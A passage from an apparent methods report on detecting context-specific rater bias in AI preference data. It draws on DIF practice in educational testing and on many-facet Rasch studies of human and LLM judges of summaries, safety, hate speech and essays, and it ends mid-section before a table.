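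*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes another design, in which an algorithm lists every possible pair of raters and assigns responses to each pair in turn. Twenty raters form 190 pairs, so with 1,900 responses each pair would share 10 and each rater would score 190. To detect context-specific bias, a project would have to repeat this rotation within each prompt type.

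Once collection is over, the analyst can link the subsets only by making an assumption. The Facets manual suggests treating groups of examinees as equally able on average if they were assigned at random, or treating the tasks as equally difficult. Random assignment also justifies treating groups of AI responses as equally good on average. If the company instead sent the hardest medical cases to experts, this assumption would make a real difference in quality look like rater bias. The manual also recommends running made-up data through the planned design before collection starts, which would reveal missing links while they are still easy to fix.

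### Linkage in public preference data

*Preference Dissection*, a dataset page from Stanford's AIMS Lab, describes an unusually well-linked matrix in which about 32 LLM judges compare responses on 5,239 items. The data come from *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which sampled pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. The sample includes 400 pairs with unsafe prompts and 400 or 820 from each of ten other categories, such as code, advice and creative writing. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to reduce position bias.

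Any two judges therefore share at least 400 pairs in every category. If they disagree on 30% of 400 pairs, the 120 disagreements give about a 59% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 within one category. The odds ratios in two categories would have to differ by a factor of about 2.1 to give 80% power to detect the difference. Testing all 496 pairs of judges in all 11 categories would produce about 273 false flags at the 5% level.

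The data are less useful for studying human raters. Li and colleagues treat all the human users' votes as those of a single judge, and the Stanford matrix leaves these votes out. An analyst can use the original data to compare this combined human judge with each LLM judge on the same pairs, but can't tell whether a difference comes from many users or a few. The quality ratings that accompany the data come mostly from GPT-4-Turbo, one of the 32 judges, so matching on them would count some of that judge's biases as quality.

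AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* has far more human votes, with 128,287 comparisons among 53 AI models. But each voter judged a pair of responses to a prompt they had written, and prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. The votes have enough models in common to rank the models, but almost no shared response pairs that analysts could use to separate a voter's bias from the quality of the particular responses. The matrix also codes a "both bad" vote as a loss, so an analyst studying length bias should use the original votes.

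More votes of the same kind would make the ranking more precise but wouldn't add these links. A site like this could create the links by showing a sample of its medical pairs to several other voters and to experts.

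## The record of educational testing

Testing agencies have screened questions for DIF for more than three decades. They adopted the methods after a long dispute over simpler comparisons between racial groups, which did not separate impact from bias.

### From item bias to DIF

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American courts and researchers began to examine whether admissions and employment tests were fair. According to *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*, they looked first at fairness to African Americans and later at fairness to women, language minorities, immigrants and people with disabilities.

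Federal agencies used a rule of thumb to compare the pass rates of different groups. A pass rate below 80% of another group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then remove the difference or show that the test is related to the job. For example, if 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the second rate is 75% of the first and falls below the threshold. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, describe this rule and argue that it gave weak protection. The rule measures impact, so whether the test is biased has to be examined afterwards.

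Early methods for single questions also compared groups without matching them on ability. One method plotted each question as a point, with the white success rate on one axis and the Black success rate on the other, and treated points far from the general trend as suspect. This allows for an overall gap between the groups, but it can still flag an unbiased question that measures ability better than the others, because such a question produces a larger gap. For example, if one candidate is half a unit above average ability and another is half a unit below, their chances of success on an unbiased question of average difficulty are 73% and 27% when the question has a discrimination of 2, but 56% and 44% when it has a discrimination of 0.5.

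Golden Rule, an insurance company, and several Black plaintiffs brought a bias suit against ETS and Illinois's insurance director over the state's licensing exam for insurance agents, which ETS produced. They settled in November 1984, after eight years. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported the terms. A question met the new standard if at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly, and if the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS had to build new versions of the exam from such questions as long as it had enough of them.

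Under that standard, the division problem described earlier would fail because of its 16-point gap, even though it is sound, and the cricket problem would pass because it had no overall gap, even though it has DIF.

ETS's general counsel called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from different success rates that a test was biased. Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped shape the settlement, argued that if two questions cover the same content and are equally hard, nobody has a good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. His argument is persuasive if the questions are otherwise equal, but the one with the smaller gap may be a poorer measure of ability. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the settlement's procedure to questions from the SAT, a college admissions test. It found the procedure ineffective at detecting biased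 questions and warned that it could make tests less reliable and valid.

Education Week (1985) reported Justice Department charges over an ETS exam on which minority applicants had done worse than on the exam it replaced. Civil rights, student and education reform groups founded the campaign group FairTest in 1985. FairTest's *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* (1995) credits the Golden Rule settlement with prompting the group's creation.

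Holland and Thayer's version of the Mantel-Haenszel procedure gave ETS a way to compare candidates only with others who had similar scores. *The Origins of Procedures for Using Differential Item Functioning Statistics* (Zieky, 2011) covers the Golden Rule case in its history of how ETS came to use DIF. Researchers had called the effect "item bias", which suggests that the item is unfair. Holland and Thayer's 1988 chapter has "differential item performance" in its title, and the field settled on "differential item functioning". Both newer terms describe a statistical result and leave open whether it is unfair. By 2022, ETS was listing DIF analysis, along with item-writing guidelines and fairness reviews, as a traditional way to keep bias out of tests.

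### From a flag to a decision

Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer on a licensing exam for nurses. Suppose that, among candidates with the same total score, 80% of women and 65% of men answer it correctly. With men as the reference group, delta is +1.80, which puts the question in category C if the sample is large enough. If all nurses ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the difference. On a general-knowledge test for people without nursing training, the same question with the same delta might be unfair. Delta alone therefore cannot show whether a question is fair, because fairness also depends on the purpose of the test.

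ETS tries out many questions on candidates before using them for scores. When its staff assemble a test, they choose category A questions first and turn to category B if they run short. They can use a category C question only if the test needs it to cover important content. They must then record the reason, get a second reviewer's agreement, and justify the conclusion that the difference is not unfair. They also avoid using up the category A questions on the first version of a test, because later versions would then have more and more DIF.

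When too few people take part in the tryout to support a DIF analysis, ETS can run the analysis after the exam but before it reports the scores. Reviewers who did not work on the test examine every category C question, and people from outside ETS join the review sessions, because developers may be too lenient toward questions they chose. If the reviewers decide that a question may be unfair, ETS must leave it out of the scores.

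These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a category C question. Shapiro and colleagues had complained that test developers did not say whether a suspect question needed positive evidence to stay in the test or further negative evidence to be removed, and that "human judgment" could hide the lack of a standard.

Flags can also guide the writing of new questions. Years of ETS data showed that questions on military topics tend to be harder for women than for matched men. ETS therefore does not write such questions for tests of general skills, but American history tests still have to cover wars.

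### Why many flags have no clear explanation

Patterns as clear as the military one seem to be unusual. In Lin and Steedle's study, reviewers almost never found a reason for the flags. If most of those flags were due to chance, reviewers who explained every one would have been inventing reasons.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried to predict DIF from a question's wording alone. Their data covered 42,180 English and mathematics questions for grades 3 to 11, which students in 20 US states and territories had answered. They trained a language model, DeBERTa, on about 80% of the questions and tested its predictions on about 10% that it had not seen. Across eight pairs of groups, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.32. Half of the comparisons appear below:

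| Groups compared | Standard deviation of DIF estimates | Average standard error | Variance due to sampling error | R² of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.52 | 0.27 | 27% | 0.32 |
| Hispanic and white students | 0.49 | 0.31 | 40% | 0.16 |
| English learners and other students | 0.89 | 0.37 | 17% | 0.08 |
| Native American and white students | 0.40 | 0.47 | All of it | 0.04 |

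The fourth column is a rough calculation, the squared standard error divided by the squared standard deviation. The estimates for Native American students vary no more than they would by chance, so there was little for any method to predict. The result for English learners is more informative, because DIF was large and fairly well measured, yet the wording of the questions predicted very little of it. However, the model had no access to images or reading passages, and 37% of the questions relied on a passage.

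Maeda and Lu also estimated which words the predictions depended on. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with questions that favored girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" were associated with questions that favored boys. They attribute this to girls tending to write better than boys with the same total score. Writing questions make up only a small part of the test, so they show DIF for the same reason as the geometry question described earlier. A reviewer who checks such a question for unfair content will find none.

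Other words are harder to interpret. The names "Karen" and "Aaron" were linked to questions that favored white students, but so were "an" and "two". When Maeda and Lu trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of word scores correlated at only 0.60. They warn that the links are not causal, so deleting a word might leave the DIF unchanged. The method is more useful for suggesting where a reviewer might look than for replacing a DIF analysis.

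Explanations of rater bias need the same caution. A project could mix flagged prompt types with unflagged ones and ask reviewers to explain the bias in each, without telling them which were flagged. If the reviewers find equally convincing reasons for both, their explanations are not evidence of bias.

### Bias among human examiners

Examiners who score essays and speech are a closer match for people who rate AI responses. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) studied a German language test for foreign applicants to German universities. In April 2002, 29 raters scored essays by 1,359 candidates, and 31 raters scored recorded speech by 1,348. Two raters independently scored each performance. All the raters were experienced teachers and specialists whom the test's organizers had selected, trained and monitored.

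Despite this preparation, the strictest and most lenient essay raters were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the range among the candidates. Two strict raters gave one candidate an average of 4.33, and two lenient raters gave another 4.50. Adjusting for severity raised the first candidate's average to 4.65 and lowered the second's to 4.03. The cut-off for the top level was 4.5, so the adjustment moved the first candidate up a level and the second down. Adjusting everyone's scores would have changed 13.5% of the levels in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

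Severity also depended on what the raters were scoring. Each essay received separate scores for overall impression, treatment of the task and language. In 33 of the 87 rater-criterion pairs, the rater was significantly stricter or more lenient than the model predicted, compared with about four expected by chance. For speaking, this was true of 43 of the 279 rater-task pairs, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The speaking result is the closer parallel to context-specific bias, because all the tasks were supposed to measure the same ability, just as a rater should apply the same standard to medicine and coding.

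Gender bias was less common. Raters could see the candidates' names on the essays and hear their voices on the recordings. Eckes compared each rater's severity toward men and women and found a significant difference for 3 of the 29 essay raters and 6 of the 31 speaking raters. None of these differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, and Eckes concluded that the raters as a group were not biased.

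The results for individual speaking raters are less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. Six of the 31 raters differed significantly in how strictly they scored men and women, whereas chance would produce one or two. Three of the six were stricter with men and three were more lenient, so their biases would largely cancel in a group average. An overall test was not significant (a statistic of 65.1 against an expected 62), but it counted two deviations per rater, one for men and one for women. These mirror each other because both are measured from the rater's own average. The expected value should therefore be about half as large, which would make the result highly significant. Some speaking raters probably did treat men and women differently, although the data are too sparse to identify which ones.

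The finding that the raters as a group were unbiased depends on outside evidence, because a bias shared by all raters would look like a real difference between men and women. Women scored 0.44 logits higher in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Eckes compared this with a review of 165 earlier studies, in which women led by 0.09 standard deviations in essay writing and 0.33 in speech. A rough conversion based on the test's reliability puts the gaps on the German test at about 0.17 standard deviations in writing and 0.09 in speaking. The women did a little better than expected in writing and worse than expected in speaking. This could reflect a modest shared bias, or these candidates may differ from the people in the earlier studies.

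Music examiners' severity varied more with context. Wesolowski, Wind and Engelhard (2015), in *Rater Fairness in Music Performance Assessment*, analyzed 24 expert raters' judgments of middle school, high school, college and professional ensembles. Of 92 interactions between a rater and a school level, 14 were significant, about three times as many as chance would produce, involving ten of the raters. A judge who expects less of a middle school band might give it more credit for the same playing, and a rater who expects little of AI medical advice could be lenient in the same way.

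Researchers also compared human examiners with essay-scoring programs long before language models scored essays. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, studied essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, a test of English. They compared human scores with those from e-rater, an ETS program that combines measures of features such as grammar and organization. The two sets of scores were similar for most groups by gender, ethnicity and country, with notable exceptions. For example, the program gave essays from mainland China higher scores than people did.

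A gap like this does not show whether the human raters or the program erred. The program might overrate fluent memorized passages, or human raters might be too harsh on phrasing they associate with one country. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated such gaps on the GRE and found that the human raters did not fully follow the official scoring guide. Treating the human scores as correct would have hidden that problem. ETS limited the effect of these gaps by using e-rater to check human scores and adding another human rating when the two differed widely.

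### Applying this experience to preference data

The Golden Rule settlement's one real strength was that it set its thresholds publicly and in advance. A company can do the same with a better statistic. Before looking at the votes, it could decide that two specialists will review any prompt type in category C, and that the labels will stay out of training until the specialists approve them. A company that chose the threshold afterward could set it just high enough to spare the raters it wanted to keep. The rule should require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance.

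The specialists should not be the people who wrote the rating guidelines, for the same reason that ETS brings in reviewers who did not work on the test. They decide whether the difference matters for the purpose of the ratings, as with the breast cancer question. The company should also repeat the screening when its raters, guidelines or AI systems change. ETS can screen a question at the tryout and again after the exam. Similarly, the company can screen a pilot batch of preference data and then the full set of labels before training on them.

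Even repeated screening will not find a fault that affects the whole dataset. Shapiro and colleagues, who had represented Golden Rule in the lawsuit, raised this objection to the standard methods for test questions. Suppose 99 questions each lower a group's success rate by 3 percentage points and one lowers it by 10. Screening can find the last question, but removing it reduces the average loss only from 3.07 points to 3. The objection is correct, although their preferred remedy of choosing questions with small racial gaps has the problems described above.

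They also describe how ordinary quality control can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 20 of 100 questions favor one group. The bias is part of the total score, so those 20 questions tend to correlate with the total better than the other 80 do. Developers who keep the questions with the highest correlations will make each new version of the test more biased. A company that keeps only the raters who agree most with the majority could lose its accurate raters in the same way.

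An outside measure of success would reveal a shared fault, but it is hard to get. Employers can compare test scores with job performance only for the people they hired, most of whom passed the test. Similarly, a company can see how medical advice worked out only for the answers it showed to patients, and it may have chosen those answers using the same faulty ratings.

The German test's trained and monitored teachers still differed widely in severity, so a company should not expect more consistency from crowd workers with a few minutes of instruction. Rating projects also have less control over their material than testing agencies do. Agencies write their own questions and try them out first, whereas users of an AI system write whatever prompts they like. An agency can usually replace a bad question with another on the same topic, but a company that finds biased judgments on medicine cannot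 drop medicine from its data if people will ask the system for medical advice. It has to retrain the raters, replace them or correct their judgments.

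## Rater models fitted to scores given by people and language models

Several research teams have fitted many-facet Rasch and related models to real scores for AI outputs and online comments. Most estimated how strict each rater was overall, but few let that strictness vary with the material being rated, which is necessary for detecting context-specific bias.

### Summaries scored by fifteen people

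Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarizing news articles. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 systems, including human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7.

Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Kappa was much lower because it discounts chance matches, which are common when so many scores are 7s.

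The study fitted a separate model to each system's ratings. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict, but the same rater's estimated severity also varied from system to system. Some of that variation could be noise, because each combination of rater and system had only about 22 ratings on average, and the study did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Every text was a news summary and the study varied only the author, so the results cannot show whether severity depends on the type of prompt.

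Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by one that OpenAI had trained on human-written news summaries. When the rater model accounted for each rater's severity and use of middle scores, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

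The new ranking is open to doubt for two reasons. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a rater's general severity lowered every system's scores by about the same amount and should have changed their order very little. Second, the systems were fitted separately, and each fit has to set either the average severity or the average quality by convention, usually at zero. Fixing average severity prevents the fit from correcting for raters who were strict on that system as a group, while fixing average quality means the averages cannot rank the systems. The study does not explain how the 19 sets of estimates were put on one scale.

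Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a model with a facet for the system, but could not estimate it because of identification problems. A likely reason is the location shift described earlier. Each summary comes from one system, so an analyst cannot use the ratings to separate the system's term from the average quality of its summaries. The analyst could instead fit one model to all the summaries, average the quality estimates for each system, and then test for interactions between raters and systems.

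### People's judgments of safety and hate speech

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a public dataset built to record disagreement about safety. Its smaller version contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into unsafe replies. Each of 123 raters, balanced by gender and ethnicity, judged all 350, so differences between raters cannot come from some of them having been given worse conversations.

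In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a many-facet model to scores from five of these raters on 100 conversations. The raters answered six questions, such as whether a conversation contained misinformation, with "no", "unsure" or "yes". Higher scores mean more harm, so a "severe" rater in this model, meaning one who gives low scores, rarely reports harm. The most and least severe raters were 2.49 logits apart. For the same conversation and question, the least severe rater's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers were therefore about 12 times the most severe rater's.

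These are overall severities. The study reports no interactions between raters and types of content, but its other results suggest they would be worth testing. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the answers that comes from the conversations, was 0.62 for questions of political affiliation but 0.03 for violations of policy guidelines. Two raters' answers about the guidelines were negatively correlated. A single severity per rater cannot represent disagreement that is small on one question and almost total on another. Some caution is warranted because the article also contains leftover descriptions of a different dataset with a nine-point scale.

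*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 36,400 safety ratings. These probably come from DICES too, since 36,400 is exactly 350 conversations times 104 raters. Asian raters detected harm in 39.1% of cases and white raters in 28.7%, an odds ratio of 1.6. The study also reports bias patterns specific to certain content, which the overall gap could not show.

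In its simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten raters had a reliability above 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. Team size alone could explain the difference. If the smaller teams had five members, adding four more raters of the same kind would raise their reliability from 62% to about 75%.

Research on hate speech comes closer to context-specific bias because it examines whether a rater's identity matters more for some comments than for others. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ rated comments differently, in several cases, from control groups who did not. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model to the comments mentioning each of eight social groups, which gave every annotator eight scores for how readily they applied the hate label. The study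 calls these scores tendencies instead of abilities because it assumes no correct answer.

Each of these fits has its own zero point, so an analyst cannot directly compare one annotator's eight scores with each other. Evidence of context-specific bias comes instead from a change in the gap between two annotators' scores from one social group to another.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested whether rating questions worked the same way for annotators of different ages and personalities. The questions did not meet strict invariance, which requires the groups to match in how strongly each answer reflects the trait being measured, in the answer's baseline level, and in its random error. If the groups differed only in random error, one group would be answering less consistently but not leaning in any direction.

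The largest dataset in this area is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. A many-facet Rasch model combines the answers into a score for each comment, adjusted for the annotators' severity. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the scores as running from strong counterspeech to genocidal hate speech. A 2022 study of this corpus, cited by Sachdeva and Boudol, found that annotators label comments differently when they identify with the targeted group.

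### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the corpus for the closest existing application of differential rater functioning (DRF) to language models. Their nine models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Llama 3.3 70B. Because human answers fixed the scale, any departure from it could appear in the fit only as a property of the language model.

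All nine models were readier to report hatefulness than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to do so, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability. These results concern overall severity. The study then varied three conditions:

| Condition varied | Comments | Terms tested | Significant | Expected by chance |
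|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 70 | 90 | 30 | 5 to 9 |
| Group the comment targets | 5,990 | 126 | 82 | 6 to 13 |
| Order of the questions | 70 | 9 | 4 | 0 to 1 |

The last column gives the number of false alarms expected at the 5% and 10% levels, because the study marks some terms as significant from p < 0.1 and does not mention correcting for multiple tests. Even at the 10% level, the study found far more flags than expected by chance.

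The results for target groups are the closest parallel to a rater who judges medical prompts differently from coding prompts. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. The more capable models also flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

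The p-values from the individual significance tests are probably too small. The tests' degrees of freedom range from 529 to 7,959, which is what 53 to 796 comments with ten answers each would give. The tests therefore seem to treat a model's ten answers about one comment as independent. If those answers had a residual correlation of 0.2, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. Some of the 82 terms would then no longer be significant, but the general finding should still hold because the overall result is so strong (a statistic of 2,723 on 135 degrees of freedom).

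Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to report hatefulness, but the change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5), with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. Asking the questions one at a time changed most models by less than 0.2 logits, but it increased MiniMax M2.5's tendency to flag comments by 0.63 logits (an odds ratio of 1.88). Whether questions are asked together or separately can therefore matter as much as their order.

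### Whether the model or the human scale is wrong

A significant term may reflect bias in the human raters rather than in the language model, because the fit uses the human scores as the correct values.

One survey question in the study asks whether a comment calls for deliberately killing a large group of people. For a comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of the human raters said yes, compared with 11% of the language models, though both groups agreed that the comment was violent. If the comment did not call for mass killing, the models followed the question more closely than the people did, yet the analysis would record them as too strict about genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally than people do.

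The same problem affects the estimates for target groups. Suppose human raters underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.3 logits relative to other comments. A language model with no bias would get a term of −0.3 (an odds ratio of 0.74) and would seem too quick to flag these comments. A model that is too quick to flag them by 0.2 logits would get −0.5 (an odds ratio of 0.61). Both estimates are off by 0.3 logits, so the difference of 0.2 between the models is still correct.

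The uniform result for comments about Muslims is therefore ambiguous. All nine models could share a bias, perhaps because developers train them on similar data, or the human scores could be too low. The split over comments about Black people is better evidence that at least some models are biased, because an error in the human scores would push all nine in the same direction. But the split doesn't show which models are closer to the truth.

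The models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions, but they could have agreed because they share a bias.

Differences in sensitivity are another possible explanation, because they can look like context-specific bias. If a model separates mild comments from hateful ones more sharply than the human scale does, it will seem too quick to flag comments about any group that attracts unusually hateful ones. Letting sensitivity vary by model would test this explanation.

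A researcher could also re-estimate the human scores using only annotators who belong to the targeted group, and then using only those who do not. If a model's term for Muslims is close to zero with one set of scores and large with the other, much of the apparent bias comes from the choice of annotators. If the term stays the same, that explanation is less likely, although both groups of annotators could still share an error.

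Most of these doubts don't apply to the question-order result. The researchers compared each model with itself on the same comments, so errors in the human scores affect both conditions almost equally. They also changed the prompt themselves, so they have good evidence that the order caused the shift. But they did not manipulate which group a comment targeted. Comments about Muslims may differ from comments about gay people in slang, sarcasm or the events they refer to, and a model might be reacting to any of these rather than to the group itself.

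### Essays scored by twelve language models

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited twelve language models as essay graders and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting data. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older public collection. Each model scored every essay three times, so the comparison has no missing ratings.

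The main result is that the language models differed widely in overall severity. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a range of 219 points. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the language models' average severity spanned 15% to 33% of it.

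The human scores for ENEM came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. The claim that Sonnet is 189 points too strict depends on the human scores, but the range of 219 points does not, and neither do the differences between models in the hate speech study.

The audit also divided the variation in the ENEM scores by source. The right-hand column below converts each share into a standard deviation:

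| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, within a prompt | 56.7% | 117 |
| Model's overall severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Model by essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated scoring | 7.8% | 43 |
| Essay prompt | 3.5% | 29 |
| Model by essay prompt | 1.0% | 16 |

The last row measures context-specific severity, which was small. A model that was strict on one of the eight essay prompts was about equally strict on the others. This is encouraging, but the prompts all called for the same kind of essay under the same scoring rules, so they differed far less than coding and medicine do.

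Wider changes of context had larger effects. Between the Portuguese and English collections, the models' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged five of eleven models. The collections differ in language, students, genre and scoring rules, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. Sunkavalli therefore had the models rescore some of the ENEM essays with one overall score instead of five separate ones. That change alone shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. A company that uses different scoring guides for medicine and coding could easily mistake the effect of a guide for a subject-specific bias.

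Model updates could create a similar false alarm. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a company rated its coding answers before such an update and its medical answers after it, the judge would appear stricter on medicine.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity depends on essay quality. On ENEM, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Much of this could be an artifact of matching on noisy grades, as described earlier.

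The English essays allowed a better check, since two people had scored each one. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's, so the first person's errors could not create the pattern. On two of the four sets, the models still scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. These comparisons by quality and by collection were exploratory, unlike the main severity test. The data did not include the students' backgrounds, so the audit could not test for bias against particular groups.

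### Consistency and difficulty as measures of a judge

Some researchers have used item response models to measure an LLM judge's reliability, which is distinct from its bias. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges four versions of each scoring prompt, the original and three with added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. They fitted a graded-response model, which applies the two-parameter model to each step of the rating scale, treating the four versions as test questions.

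A judge passed if the versions gave similar measurements and if estimation error made up less than 30% of the variation in its quality estimates. No judge passed on every criterion. The wording barely affected GPT-4o-mini when it scored the relevance of summaries, with an inconsistency of 0.04 against a limit of 0.10, but its inconsistency was 0.92 when it scored whether the same summaries were factually consistent with their source. The effect of the wording differed between criteria, but the study fitted each criterion separately and did not test the difference.

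This method cannot detect a bias that stays the same across all four versions of the prompt. If a judge adds a point to every long answer under each version, the model attributes the extra point to the answer's quality, and the judge appears consistent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not represent self-preference, position bias or a preference for long answers, and they leave a DIF analysis of these to future work.

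On text tasks, the judges' quality estimates had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with the human scores. On image tasks the correlations were close to zero, and in some cases the judges' estimates fell as the human scores rose. The judges may have been assessing something different from what the people assessed. Since each task had its own human raters and scoring scale, the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving from text to images.

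In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and language models have trouble with the same cases. They took 1,600 summaries from SummEval that eight people had rated on four criteria and had 17 small open-weight language models rate them too. They fitted one many-facet model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings. They defined residual hardness, for each summary and criterion, as the average absolute gap between the actual ratings and those the fitted model predicted.

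Quality estimates from people and language models correlated at 0.37, but residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. Cong and colleagues conclude that model judges can agree with people about quality without finding the same cases difficult. Noise probably explains some of the difference, because each human hardness figure averages only eight gaps. If the two hardness measures had reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, their correlation could not exceed 0.39 even if people and models found exactly the same cases hard.

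The differences between criteria are more informative. The study classed a case as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The gap on consistency remained when the researchers used only the three expert raters and the seven largest language models. This is evidence that the criterion matters, but it does not show the direction of any bias. For example, a summary's hardness is 0.8 whether four judges all score it 0.8 points too high or two score it 0.8 too high and two score it 0.8 too low. Averaging the signed gaps separately for each judge and criterion would distinguish a lenient judge from an erratic one. Even then, leniency on consistency that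 all 17 judges shared would not show up, because the model would estimate consistency to be an easier criterion.

Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for language models. For consistency ratings, a classifier ranked such a case above another randomly chosen case 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers of digits and negations were among its most useful predictors. This could be because the language models struggle to check facts, or because summaries with many digits may be about subjects that are harder to judge, such as sport or company profits. We can't tell which from the ratings, because nobody changed the digits while keeping the rest of the summary the same.

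## Regression studies of pairwise preferences

Researchers who study LLM judges seldom mention DIF, but many fit regressions to pairwise preferences that estimate nearly the same quantities. With d for A's lead in quality and x for its lead in a feature such as length, the DIF regression described earlier is

logit P(A preferred to B) = a·d + δ·x

In the model, rater group and prompt type change the sensitivity to quality, a, and the preference for the feature, δ. Each published model omits some of these effects, most often those of prompt type.

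### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system. Its early rankings rewarded long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) dealt with this by fitting the judge's verdicts to a regression:

logit P(system preferred to baseline) = s + φ × (difference in length) + ψ × (difficulty of the instruction)

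Each system has its own s, φ and ψ. After fitting the model, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, as if both systems' answers were equally long. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

The terms s and ψ together represent quality. They imply that a system's lead over the baseline is the same on all equally difficult instructions. This assumption allows the model to separate length from quality, which comparisons alone cannot do when every response has its own quality. But if a system writes more when it has more to say, φ will include some of the effect of quality.

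The model has no term for rater group because there is only one judge. Difficulty changes the quality term but not φ, so the length effect is an average over all instructions. If a judge rewarded length only in medical answers, the correction would penalize long coding answers too much and long medical answers too little.

Later studies mostly compare LLM judges with people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. If people and a judge both value a feature, removing the judge's entire preference for it can make its judgments less like people's.

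### The same pairs judged by people and language models

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* used two sets of answers to scientific questions. SciArena supplied 12,249 pairs of answers from 23 AI systems, with votes from 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 pairs from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with votes from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. The study also ran four open-weight LLM judges on every pair in both orders.

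The study fitted one logistic regression to the people's votes and a separate one to each judge's votes. In the SciArena version, random terms for the two AI systems serve as a proxy for quality and can vary with the type and field of the question. The features are differences in the number, diversity and age of the citations, in length, and in how much of the content is unique to one answer. Comparing a feature's coefficient across two fits serves the same purpose as the group term in a DIF regression.

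The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation:

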